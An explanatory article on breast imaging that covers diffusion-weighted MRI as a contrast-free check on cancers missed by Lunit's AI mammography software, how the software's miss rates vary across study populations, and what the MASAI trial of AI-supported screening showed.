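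An MRI scanner gets its signal from hydrogen nuclei, most of which are in water and fat. For DWI, the scanner suppresses the signal from fat. Each nucleus is a tiny magnet that turns like a spinning top, and it turns faster in a stronger magnetic field. A pulse of radio waves sets the nuclei turning in step, and while they stay in step they give off a radio signal that the scanner measures.

The scanner then switches on a magnetic gradient for a few hundredths of a second. The gradient makes the field slightly stronger on one side of the breast than on the other, so nuclei closer to the strong side turn faster and get further ahead. A moment later, a second gradient pulse reverses the effect. The reversal is exact for water molecules that have stayed in place, and their nuclei fall back into step. Molecules that have moved get the correction for their new position, which is the wrong amount,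 so their nuclei stay out of step and their signals partly cancel. As a result, the image darkens wherever water moves freely.

Heat keeps water molecules moving. In fluid they can drift a long way, but in tissue they keep running into cell membranes. Cells are usually packed more tightly in tumours than in normal tissue, so the water has less room to move. A tumour therefore keeps more of its signal and appears as a bright spot on a darker background.

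One equation describes the loss of signal:

S = S0 × exp(−b × ADC)

S0 is the signal from a point in the breast without the diffusion gradients, and S is the signal with them. The people running the scan choose the b-value, in seconds per square millimetre (s/mm²), which combines the strength, length and spacing of the gradient pulses. The apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), in mm²/s, measures how freely water moves in the tissue. It is called "apparent" because it depends on obstacles in the tissue as well as the water's own motion.

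A tumour might have an ADC of 0.0010 mm²/s and the glandular tissue beside it an ADC of 0.0018 mm²/s, with the same S0 for both. At b = 800 s/mm², b × ADC is 0.8 for the tumour and 1.44 for the glandular tissue. The table shows how much signal each keeps (the values are illustrative).

| | b = 0 | b = 800 | b = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, ADC 0.0010 | 100% | 45% | 22% |
| Glandular tissue, ADC 0.0018 | 100% | 24% | 7% |
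| Tumour signal ÷ glandular signal | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

A higher b-value makes the tumour stand out more, but it also leaves less signal overall, so random noise obscures more of the image. *New lens on breast health* (2026), a Turkish study of 68 suspicious lesions (areas of abnormal tissue), cites a European recommendation of 800 as the compromise, along with a second image at 50 or below. Because the equation predicts the signal at any b-value, a computer can calculate images for b-values that the scanner did not use. The Turkish team calculated images for values as high as 5,000. The very high values helped to separate cancers from benign lesions when the lesion did not form a distinct lump, but had no advantage for lumps.

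Two images with different b-values are enough to calculate the ADC at every point. If a tumour's signal falls from 100 to 45 between b = 0 and b = 800, its ADC is ln(100/45) ÷ 800, or about 0.0010. Radiologists use the ADC because a spot can be bright even when water moves through it easily. For example, tissue with an ADC of 0.0018 but twice the tumour's S0 would have a signal of 47 at b = 800, slightly brighter than the tumour's 45.

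Researchers have not agreed on an ADC below which a lesion counts as suspicious. *Diffusion-Weighted Whole-Body Imaging with Background Body Signal Suppression (DWIBS)-Based Non-Contrast Breast MRI*, a report from a Japanese screening programme, uses 0.0010, while an American research group used 0.00153 to decide which lesions needed a biopsy. The ADC values of cancers and benign lesions overlap, so any cut-off misclassifies some of them. *Applying ADC cutoff value finds more breast lesions on MRI*, by Allegretto, describes a Seoul study in which a cut-off still made MRI before surgery better at diagnosing additional lesions in women with breast cancer. The researchers wrote that this may help reduce the anxiety and cost of unnecessary procedures and surgery.

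### What the two radiologists found

In the study of 414 women, one radiologist used DWI to find 83.5% of the 127 cancers that AI had missed, and the other found 79.5%, according to EMJ. That comes to 106 and 101 cancers. With only 127 cancers, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference between the two radiologists could be due to chance.

Adding these cancers to the 287 that the software had already found gives the combined result:

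| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Software's misses found on DWI | 106 | 101 |
| Found by software or on DWI | 393 | 388 |
| Share of all 414 cancers | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Found by neither | 21 | 26 |

EMJ described the agreement between the two readers as "substantial". Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. "Substantial" conventionally means a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80. The correction for chance matters because two readers who each find about 80% of the cancers would agree on about 70% of them even if their misses were unrelated. If EMJ's description refers to the 127 cancers the software missed, the readers disagreed on roughly 9 to 15 of them and both missed 16 to 19, which means about 4% to 5% of the 414 cancers were missed by the software and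 both radiologists.

DWI worked best on cancers larger than 1 cm and on those invisible on the mammogram (occult cancers), but EMJ gave no figures for these groups. The advantage for occult cancers is plausible, because an occult tumour may be fairly large but covered by dense tissue, which hides it on an X-ray but matters less on DWI. However, a commenter in Liquidity's thread who had read the paper wrote that nearly half of the cancers missed on DWI were also occult. If that is right, the first radiologist found roughly 49 of the 59 occult cancers (about 83%) and 57 of the 68 visible ones (about 84%). The comment is loosely worded and may refer only to the software's misses, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

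The combined figure of 94.9%, which is not a screening result, is the share of cancers that at least one of the two tests found, so adding a second test could only raise it. A second test also gives a healthy woman another chance of a false alarm, but the study could not measure how often this happens because it included no healthy women.

The figure also does not show how much the software contributed. ReachMD wrote that radiologists also read the DWI scans of the 287 cancers the software detected, but neither ReachMD nor EMJ reported how many of those cancers the radiologists found. If they found nearly all of them, DWI alone would have come close to the combined result.

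### What the readers knew

Radiologists who know that every patient has cancer can call faint spots suspicious without risking a false alarm about a healthy woman. One commenter said that people are good at finding patterns when they want to find them. EMJ and ReachMD did not report whether anyone had told the two radiologists that all 414 women had cancer.

An earlier study suggests that the readers did know there was cancer to find. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Fused Diffusion-Weighted Imaging*, tested DWI on 194 women at Pusan National University Yangsan Hospital. Their co-authors include Jin You Kim and Jin Joo Kim, probably the same people listed first and second on the study of 414 women. The researchers told their readers that every woman had cancer in one breast but withheld the other clinical and pathological findings. The readers still had to mark the right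 spot, so they could not score by calling everything positive.

The readers may also have been unusually skilled. Jin You Kim co-wrote *Unenhanced Breast MRI With Diffusion-Weighted Imaging for Breast Cancer Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues), which examined whether training improves how breast radiologists read contrast-free MRI. Radiologists who rarely read DWI on its own might find fewer cancers than a team that studies it.

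### How it compares with contrast-enhanced MRI

Contrast-enhanced MRI is the most sensitive test for breast cancer, so it is a natural standard for judging DWI. In the Yangsan study, two radiologists, with six and two years of experience, read both types of scan for each woman. The DWI images were laid over ordinary contrast-free MRI images, which add anatomical detail. The contrast-enhanced scan was an abbreviated one, with one set of images taken before the injection and one immediately after. Each radiologist found 174 of the 194 cancers (89.7%) on DWI. On the contrast-enhanced scans, one found 184 (94.8%) and the other 183 (94.3%).

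Lee, Jeong and colleagues called these results comparable because the differences were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.057 and 0.092. That conclusion is too favourable to DWI. They used a chi-square test, which treats the two sets of scans as if they came from different women. A test that compared each woman's two scans would have been more likely to detect a difference. Both radiologists also saw five cancers with contrast that neither saw on DWI. The study was a fairly easy test of both methods, because the researchers had excluded 21 women with poor-quality MRI images and most of the tumours that formed lumps were 2 cm or larger.

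Two Korean studies from 2024 were a harder test. They covered "clinically occult" cancers, which cause no symptoms but may still be visible on a mammogram. In *Performance of high-resolution diffusion-weighted magnetic resonance imaging* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists reviewed the scans of 303 women with early cancers found on screening images. Of the cancers, 207 were invasive and under 2 cm. The rest were ductal carcinoma in situ, some of which had just begun to spread beyond the milk duct.

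In *High-resolution diffusion-weighted MRI plus mammography for detecting clinically occult breast cancers* (2024), Kim, Shin and colleagues studied 281 women with dense breasts. Their study is more informative about false alarms because 314 of the 544 breasts studied had no cancer. The two research teams overlap, so some women may be in both studies.

| Study | Mammography | DWI | Contrast-enhanced MRI |
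|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 194 women | not compared | 89.7% (both readers) | 94.8% and 94.3% |
| Lee, Shin and colleagues, 303 women | 54.8% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| Kim, Shin and colleagues, 281 women | 57.9% | 77.0% | higher than DWI |
| Same 281 women, MRI read with the mammogram | | 88.6% | 90.9% |

DWI found many more cancers than mammography, and contrast-enhanced MRI found slightly more than DWI, by two to six percentage points where both figures are available. Of the 127 cancers that AI missed, some that the radiologists could not find on DWI would therefore probably have shown up with contrast. Lee, Shin and colleagues also tested ultrasound, which found 71.0% of cancers.

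Reading the mammogram together with the MRI narrowed the gap, probably in part because mammograms show the tiny calcium specks that often accompany ductal carcinoma in situ, and MRI does not show these specks directly. In Kim, Shin and colleagues' study, specificity was 97.1% for DWI plus mammography and 96.2% for contrast-enhanced MRI plus mammography. At these rates, the 314 cancer-free breasts would produce about 9 false alarms with DWI and 12 with contrast.

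These specificity figures are encouraging, but they do not fill the gap in the study of 414 women. More than half of the cancer-free breasts belonged to women having an MRI before surgery for cancer in the other breast, and 42% of all the breasts contained cancer. A radiologist at a screening clinic would see very few cancers and might use a different threshold for calling something suspicious.

### What leaving out the injection saves

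Without an injection, staff do not need to place a needle in a vein, buy a contrast agent or watch for a reaction. Some women cannot have the standard gadolinium-based agents because their kidneys work poorly or they have reacted to one before. Researchers have found that gadolinium can remain in the brain for a long time, particularly after repeated injections, which is a drawback for a test that healthy women might have every year or two.

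The saving in scanner time is less certain. DWI is much quicker than a full contrast-enhanced examination, which follows the contrast agent through the breast over several minutes, but an abbreviated contrast scan can take even less imaging time. The DWI scan took 2.1 minutes in Usui, Goto and colleagues (2026), *Additional diagnostic value of lesion visibility on diffusion-weighted imaging*, 5 minutes 20 seconds in the Yangsan study, and 6 minutes 32 seconds in the Turkish study. The two sets of images for Yangsan's abbreviated contrast scan took 90 seconds each.

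Newer software may change that comparison. Hall reports a study of 146 women in which a different way of collecting the DWI data, combined with deep-learning image reconstruction, shortened the scan by more than two minutes. The images also had less noise and showed lesions more clearly. The neural network helped turn the raw scanner data into images, which radiologists would still have to interpret.

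### Where DWI fails

The main weakness of contrast-free MRI is in detecting small tumours. An MRI image consists of small blocks called voxels, each with a single brightness value. In the Yangsan study, a DWI voxel measured 2 × 2 × 4 mm, about 30 times the volume of a voxel in the contrast-enhanced images. A tumour only a few millimetres across may not completely fill any voxel, and when a voxel contains both tumour and normal tissue, the scanner averages their signals. In the example at b = 800, a voxel that is half tumour and half glandular tissue would have a signal of about 34, or 1.4 times the glandular signal, compared with 1.9 times for a voxel containing only tumour.

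Lee, Jeong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which DWI found 93% of cancers of at least 1 cm but only 59% of smaller ones. In their own study, three of the five cancers that readers found only with contrast were lumps of 1 cm or less. Finer images should help, and the two 2024 studies used voxels of roughly 4 to 5 cubic millimetres. But a smaller voxel contains less water, so it gives a weaker signal, and the gradients have already reduced that signal.

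This weakness matters for the proposed use of DWI as a safety net. The software also tended to miss small tumours, so DWI is least dependable for some of the cancers that most need a second test.

DWI images are also prone to distortion. The scanner usually collects their data in very rapid bursts, which makes them sensitive to small irregularities in the magnetic field, such as those where tissue meets air. These irregularities can stretch the image or shift a bright spot from its true position. Laying the DWI image over an ordinary MRI image, as in the Yangsan study, helps readers work out where a spot belongs.

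Some cancers do not form a lump. Ductal carcinoma in situ often spreads along the milk ducts, a pattern radiologists call a non-mass lesion. Usui and colleagues examined 40 suspicious lesions, most of them no larger than 1 cm, that had first appeared on contrast-enhanced MRI. On DWI, both readers could see all 11 cancers that formed lumps. Of the 8 non-mass cancers, one reader could see 3 at b = 800 and the other could see 6.

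Usui and colleagues told the readers where each lesion was and let them consult the contrast-enhanced images. That help matters when comparing their perfect score for small lumps with the 59% from the earlier study, because finding a 7 mm tumour without a hint is much harder than confirming that a marked spot is bright.

In the same study, 11 of the 21 lesions that were not cancer were false alarms, bright enough at b = 800 to count as positive, which gives a specificity of 47.6%. The 21 included lesions that already looked suspicious, so the false-alarm rate among ordinary healthy women should be far lower, as it was in Kim, Shin and colleagues' study. Measuring the ADC did not help distinguish cancers from other lesions, since their average values did not differ significantly. With lesions this small, voxels that mix the lesion with its surroundings may blur the difference.

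### Software that reads DWI

The software in the January story did not read MRI scans, despite EMJ's wording, but other researchers have built programs that do. In *Including AI in diffusion-weighted breast MRI has potential to increase reader confidence*, Bounias, Simons and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 824 breast DWI examinations from 2017 to 2020 and tested it on 235 from the first half of 2021.

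On its own, the program had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.85), which means it would score a random examination with cancer higher than a random examination without cancer about 78% of the time. Among women of screening age, the AUC was 0.82.

An AUC of 0.78 is too low for the program to replace a radiologist, but it could still sort scans. The researchers estimated that, with the threshold set low enough to catch 96% of the cancers, the program could remove 20.9% of the examinations from radiologists' workload. The other 4% of cancers would go undetected unless another test found them.

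Bounias and colleagues also had three radiologists read the scans with and without the program's help. With the program, one radiologist found 63 of 69 malignant lesions instead of 59, and another found 64 instead of 62. The readers also put 29% fewer cases in the "probably benign" category, a rating that often leads to a repeat scan months later because the radiologist cannot quite rule out cancer. Agreement between readers rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.57, still short of "substantial". The gains of four and two lesions are small, and the researchers asked for larger studies.

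*Deep Learning Applied to Diffusion-weighted Imaging for Differentiating Malignant from Benign Breast Tumours* (Iima, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI models with radiologists at judging whether a known tumour was malignant or benign. This is a narrower task than acting as a safety net for mammography, where a program would first have to find any tumour, and most of the breasts it examined would not contain one.

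## What a 30.7% miss rate measures

The software's false-negative rate of 30.7% (127 of 414 cancers) was calculated only among women known to have cancer. A woman at a screening clinic has the software's result and wants to know whether she has cancer. She cannot learn that from the study, and the miss rate at her clinic could also be quite different from 30.7%.

### The margin of error

With only 414 women, chance could have moved the result by a few percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how far. If researchers repeated the study many times with new samples of similar women, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a proportion p among n women, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.307 × 0.693/414), or about 0.023. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 26% to 35%, so the data are consistent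 with a true miss rate of one in three but not one in five.

This calculation covers only chance, not differences between hospitals, software versions and groups of patients, which can be much larger. Choi, An and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, ran version 1.1.3.0 of Lunit's program on the mammograms of 392 women with breast cancer at another Korean hospital, using the same cut-off of 10. The women's average age was also similar, at 57.3. The software missed 57 cancers, or 14.5%, with an interval of about 11% to 18%. That is so far below 26% that chance can hardly explain the gap. Progress in the software can't explain it either, since the older version missed fewer.

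### What changes when most women are healthy

The study included no healthy women, so it could not measure specificity, the share of healthy women whom a test clears. It also could not show how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer, because that chance was 100% by design.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer, about the same proportion as in AI-STREAM, the Korean screening study. Suppose also that the AI's sensitivity is 69.3%, as in the study of 414 women. That study doesn't provide a specificity, so this example uses one from another study. RSNA's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy* gives 91.5% for a study by Su Min Ha and colleagues, who used the same product.

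| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 845 | 887 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 9,095 | 9,113 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 42 of the 887 flagged women, about 5%, have cancer. Of the 9,113 women the software clears, 18 have cancer, or about one in 500, compared with one in 167 before the test. A negative result is fairly reassuring, mainly because so few women have cancer to begin with, even though the software misses three cancers in ten.

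Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is about 91% in this example. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at about 99.4%, but would find no cancers. Two commenters in Liquidity's thread disagreed over whether the software would score better or worse in real life, and they seem to have had different measures in mind. Adding healthy women to the 414 would leave the sensitivity at 69.3% but raise the accuracy, as long as the software cleared more than 69.3% of them.

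The chance that a flagged woman has cancer depends heavily on how common cancer is in the group. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, 0.16% of all the women had cancer, compared with 1.5% of those the software flagged. In AI-STREAM, 0.6% of all the women had cancer, compared with 8.7% of the flagged women, according to AuntMinnie. In Ha's study, the figures were 2.7% of all the women and 17.3% of the flagged women, the latter according to Oner and Mokbel's *Critical appraisal of standalone AI versus radiologist interpretation in unilateral surveillance mammography* (2025). The software's specificity was similar in all three studies, between 91.5% and 94.3%.

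### Why the same software gives different miss rates

Lunit's program has missed anywhere from a tenth to two-fifths of the cancers in Korean studies.

| Women studied | Version | Cancers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, mean age 60 (AI-STREAM) | 1.1.7.1 | 148 | 10.1% |
| Invasive cancers (Woo's team) | 1.1.7.3 | 1,097 | 14.0% |
| Cancers confirmed by biopsy (Choi and colleagues) | 1.1.3.0 | 392 | 14.5% |
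| MRI before surgery (the January report) | 1.1.7.0 | 414 | 30.7% |
| Screening, mean age 43.5 (*Screening mammography performance according to breast density*) | 1.1.7.2 | 143 | 32.9% |
| Surveillance after mastectomy (Ha's team) | 1.1.7.1 | 111 | 34.2% |
| Survivors, cancer in the opposite breast (*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer*) | 1.1.7.3 and 1.1.8.1 | 454 | 40.3% |

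AI-STREAM and Ha's team used the same version of the AI and the same cut-off, yet one miss rate is more than three times the other. Most of the difference must come from which women were studied and how the researchers determined who had cancer.

A test performs differently in different groups of patients, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, which examines a test for a stomach infection, explains that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that "spectrum effect" is a better name than the more common "spectrum bias", because an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group. By that reasoning, 30.7% is a sound figure for women like the 414, but not for everyone who has a mammogram.

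The overall miss rate depends especially heavily on the share of cancers that are occult. According to counts a commenter took from the paper, the software missed nearly all of the occult cancers but only 19.3% of the visible ones. Kim and colleagues at Asan cite a range of 9% to 30% for the occult share. If the software's miss rate for each type stayed the same, its overall miss rate would be 26.2% at the low end of that range and 42.5% at the high end.

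The 414 women may well have had more tumours than usual that were hard to see on a mammogram. Surgeons use MRI scans before an operation to see how far a tumour extends, and they have more reason to order one when the mammogram shows it poorly. But some women find a lump themselves, and their larger tumours would lower the miss rate. Among the women studied by Choi and colleagues, for instance, 39% had a lump that they or a doctor could feel. Neither EMJ nor ReachMD reported how doctors first found the 414 cancers, so the selection of patients could have raised or lowered the miss rate.

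In AI-STREAM, a screening study, the software found 89.9% of the cancers, a much higher share than in the study of 414 women. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes the opposite pattern, in which a test typically becomes less sensitive when doctors move it to a population where the disease is rarer, as it is in screening.

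Part of the reason is probably that fewer missed cancers are found at screening, where most women get no second test. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Reveals Mixed Results with Standalone AI Assessment for Post-Mastectomy Surveillance* reports that ultrasound or MRI found 30 of the 38 cancers that the software missed in Ha's study. If the women had not had those scans and the 30 cancers had stayed hidden during the year of follow-up, Ha's team would have counted 81 cancers instead of 111. The software's 73 detections would then have given a sensitivity of 90%, almost the same as in AI-STREAM. Some of the 30 would have caused symptoms within the year, so this overstates the effect, but less thorough follow-up can make the same software look better.

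Age and breast density also matter. The women in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* were also attending screening, but they were on average more than 16 years younger than those in AI-STREAM, and radiologists rated 87.1% of them as having dense breasts. The software missed about a third of their cancers, close to the rate in the January report.

Interval cancers, all of which people had failed to find, are an extreme case. Diagnostic Imaging reported a study in which version 1.1.2.0 flagged only 23.5% of them, a miss rate of 76.5%.

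### How radiologists would have done

Readers of the January report asked this question most, and their answers differed widely. One commenter in Liquidity's thread cited a review as evidence that mammography's sensitivity is only 39%, not the 90–95% that many people believe. The commenter who had developed a mammography product thought software would find about two-thirds of the cancers in a group like this one, but gave no figure for people.

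No radiologists read the same mammograms blinded in the study, but the visibility grades suggest a lower limit on the share of cancers they would have missed. Even radiologists who knew that each woman had a tumour could not see 61 of the 414 cancers, so radiologists reading the mammograms in the ordinary way would probably have missed at least 14.7%. It is unknown how many more they would have missed.

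Choi and colleagues did have two radiologists read the mammograms in their own cancer-only study. Working together, the radiologists missed 36 of the 392 cancers (9.2%), while the software missed 57. But the radiologists knew the women's symptoms and could consult any earlier mammograms. Symptoms or changes since an earlier mammogram played a part in finding 17 of the 27 cancers that the radiologists found on the mammogram and the software missed. The comparison is realistic, since radiologists have such information at work, but it does not show whether they read a single mammogram better than the software does.

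#### Two studies of breast cancer survivors

In two studies from Seoul National University Hospital, the software found more cancers than radiologists did.

| | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 454 cancers in the opposite breast | 59.7% | 53.5% |
| Sensitivity, 111 cancers after mastectomy | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| Specificity, 4,073 women without cancer after mastectomy | 91.5% | 98.1% |

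The larger set of cancers comes from *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*. On the mammograms, the software found 66 cancers that the radiologists missed, the radiologists found 38 that the software missed, and both found 205. The software also wrongly flagged the mammograms of 28 of 454 survivors without a recurrence, who were matched for age and breast density.

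The radiologists' results came from their original clinical reports. Ultrasound scans usually accompanied the mammograms and may have made the radiologists less inclined to flag a faint mark on the X-ray. The researchers wrote that, for this reason, the study did not directly compare the software with radiologists.

Ha's team studied 4,184 women without symptoms who had had one breast removed. The software found 73 of the 111 cancers in the remaining breast, and the radiologists found 61. EMJ's *AI Enhances Detection of Second Breast Cancer* gives wide 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity, 56.2% to 74.5% for the software and 45.2% to 64.4% for the radiologists. The intervals overlap, but the software and the radiologists read the same mammograms, so the cancers that only one of them found are more informative. There were 20 of these, and the software found 16.

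Those extra cancers came with many more false alarms. Oner and Mokbel count 193 additional false alarms, but the published rates imply about 270, with roughly 349 healthy women flagged by the software and 77 by the radiologists. Of the women the radiologists flagged, 44.2% had cancer, compared with 17.3% for the software. Anyone can find more cancers by flagging more women, so the higher sensitivity alone does not show that the software read the mammograms better. Oner and Mokbel also point out that the radiologists had earlier mammograms to compare, which may have made the software look worse than it is.

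The two studies probably share patients, so they should not count as two independent confirmations. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer* studied women treated at the hospital between 2000 and 2018, using mammograms from 2001 to 2024. According to AuntMinnie's *AI bests rads in finding breast cancer in women with personal history*, Ha's team studied women diagnosed between 2001 and 2018, using mammograms from 2011 to 2023. Many of Ha's 111 cancers may therefore be among the 454.

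The larger study's figures strengthen that concern. Among women who had kept the treated breast, the software found 135 cancers and the radiologists 134, but among women who had had a mastectomy, the software found 136 and the radiologists 109. Nearly all of the software's advantage came from mastectomy patients, the kind Ha's team studied, possibly because radiologists normally compare the two breasts and cannot do so after a mastectomy, while the software may depend less on that comparison. Women in ordinary screening have both breasts, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

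#### Comparisons at equal strictness

A fairer comparison sets the software's threshold so that it flags about as many healthy women as the radiologists do. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) describes a British study that did this with Lunit's program, using 120 difficult examinations from the national screening programme's test for its staff. On average, the 552 human readers had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76%. The software reached 91% and 77%, but only with a threshold of about 3 instead of the developer's recommended 10.38. At the recommended setting, it would have raised fewer false alarms and probably found fewer cancers.

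Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported a similar result for Transpara, the competing program, in 42,100 screened women. The software found 48.6% of the cancers and a single radiologist found 46.9%, with almost identical specificity (97.8% and 97.7%). Radiologists working alone therefore missed more than half of the cancers, so a miss rate of 30.7% is not obviously poor by human standards.

Radiologists also differ widely in how readily they flag a mammogram. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, they found 69.9% of the cancers and the software found 67.1%, a difference that chance could explain. But the radiologists flagged 22.5% of all the women, while the software flagged only 7.1%. In Ha's study, the radiologists flagged far fewer women than the software did, just 3.3%. The software's cut-off was 10 in both studies, so most of the reversal came from the radiologists.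 They probably flagged more women in the screening study because it used each woman's first mammogram at the hospital, so they often had no earlier image for comparison. Lunit employed some of the researchers on the screening study, so its findings would be worth confirming independently.

### What a cancer-only study is good for

The January study included no healthy women, but measuring sensitivity alone still seems useful because it helps radiologists decide how far to rely on a particular product. One commenter in Liquidity's thread made this point in reply to readers who dismissed the study for leaving healthy women out. The design is also efficient. In AI-STREAM, the software missed 15 cancers among 24,543 women. At that rate, researchers would need to screen about 208,000 women to collect 127 missed cancers, and nearly all of those women would add nothing to what researchers know about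 the misses.

A large collection of misses shows users which cancers need more care. In Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools*, Ok Hee Woo, whose team studied invasive cancers, argued that knowing the features of missed cancers helps readers use the AI software appropriately.

The misses can also show what kind of fix might work. Choi and colleagues looked at the raw scores for the 27 cancers that only the radiologists had found. In 22 of them, the software had picked out the exact location but scored it below 10, which was too low to display. A lower threshold would reveal some of these cancers but also cause more false alarms.

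Lowering the threshold is not a practical way to catch other cancers. A 53-year-old woman in the same study had a lump that could be felt, and her mammogram clearly showed a 3.7 cm oval mass. The software's highest score for her mammogram was 0.85, perhaps because the mass had the smooth outline typical of a benign lump. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer*, a quarter of the women without a new cancer scored 1.5 or more, so a threshold low enough to catch this tumour would have flagged more than a quarter of them.

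## What happens when radiologists and software read together

The software in the study of 414 women worked alone. In a screening clinic, radiologists usually read the same mammograms as the software, so they can still catch a cancer it scores low if the cancer leaves some trace on the X-ray. More readers would have helped little with occult cancers, which don't show on a mammogram and, by one commenter's figures, made up nearly half of the software's 127 misses.

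### Where a low score leads

Screening programmes differ in how many people look at each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes single reading, in which one person decides, as mainly an American practice. Other countries generally use double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram. If they disagree, a panel decides. This step is called arbitration, and some clinics also use it when both readers want to recall the woman for more tests.

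Clinics can add software in several ways, and a cancer with a low score fares differently in each.

| Use of the software | Who looks at a low-scoring mammogram | When the cancer goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Aid on screen | The usual one or two readers, with no mark to guide them | They overlook it |
| Extra reader after two people | Two people | Both overlook it, as they would have without software |
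| One of two readers | One person | That person overlooks it, or arbitration dismisses it |
| Triage to one or two readers | One person | That person overlooks it |
| Rule-out | Nobody | Always |

Rule-out is riskiest for cancers that the software misses. In AI-STREAM, the Korean screening study, radiologists caught 12 of the 15 cancers that the software missed. If the clinics had used the software to rule out every mammogram below its cut-off, no radiologist would have seen those 12. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) note in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that it is still unclear how to choose a rule-out threshold.

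Using software as an extra reader is the safest option, because women with low scores still get the usual care, but it adds work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which the software sent 1,345 additional cases to human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, so finding each extra cancer took about 122 reviews. A stricter threshold would have cut the reviews to 896 and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

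### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on combined reading comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The trial covered 105,915 women with a median age of about 53 and used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a competitor of Lunit's program (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

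In the trial, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. As Larsen and colleagues explain, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings on screen for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Most of the reduction in work came from the triage. In Norway, the same version of Transpara gave about 10% of examinations a score of 10. At that rate, 100 examinations would need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% reduction in MASAI.

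Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the main results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

#### The interval cancer result

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers tested whether this rate was at most slightly higher with AI-supported reading than with double reading (a non-inferiority test).

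In such a test, researchers set a margin in advance, the largest worsening they would accept. They then calculate the ratio of the two rates and its 95% confidence interval. The new method passes if the whole interval lies below the margin. In MASAI the ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), this result met the margin.

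That is a good result for a method that needs little more than half the readings, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University nevertheless headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases" and reported a 12% reduction. The drop, from 93 women to 82, could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction non-significant.

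The interval cancers in the AI-supported group also looked less dangerous. That group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the group without AI support. It also had fewer interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive (43 compared with 59). Sánchez treats these differences as descriptive, so they are encouraging but not conclusive.

#### What the higher sensitivity means

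The difference in sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. For the AI-supported group, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

Sensitivity rose mostly because screening with AI support found more cancers, and only slightly because fewer cancers appeared afterwards (interval cancers). If AI-supported screening had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI support found roughly 75 more cancers, and there were 11 fewer interval cancers.

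Many of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she did not need. The European panel argues that the extra cancers in MASAI point to a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. The trial covered only one round of screening and did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

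#### Low-scoring cancers under the MASAI rule

In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read each mammogram that scored 9 or less. Transpara 1.7 gave a score below 10 to about 95 of the 737 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read those women's mammograms.

Some women in MASAI may well have had a cancer missed in this way that a second radiologist would have caught. The overall results suggest that the extra cancers found with AI support outnumbered any such misses, since the AI-supported group had more cancers found at screening and no clear increase in interval cancers.

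### Lunit's program as an aid on screen

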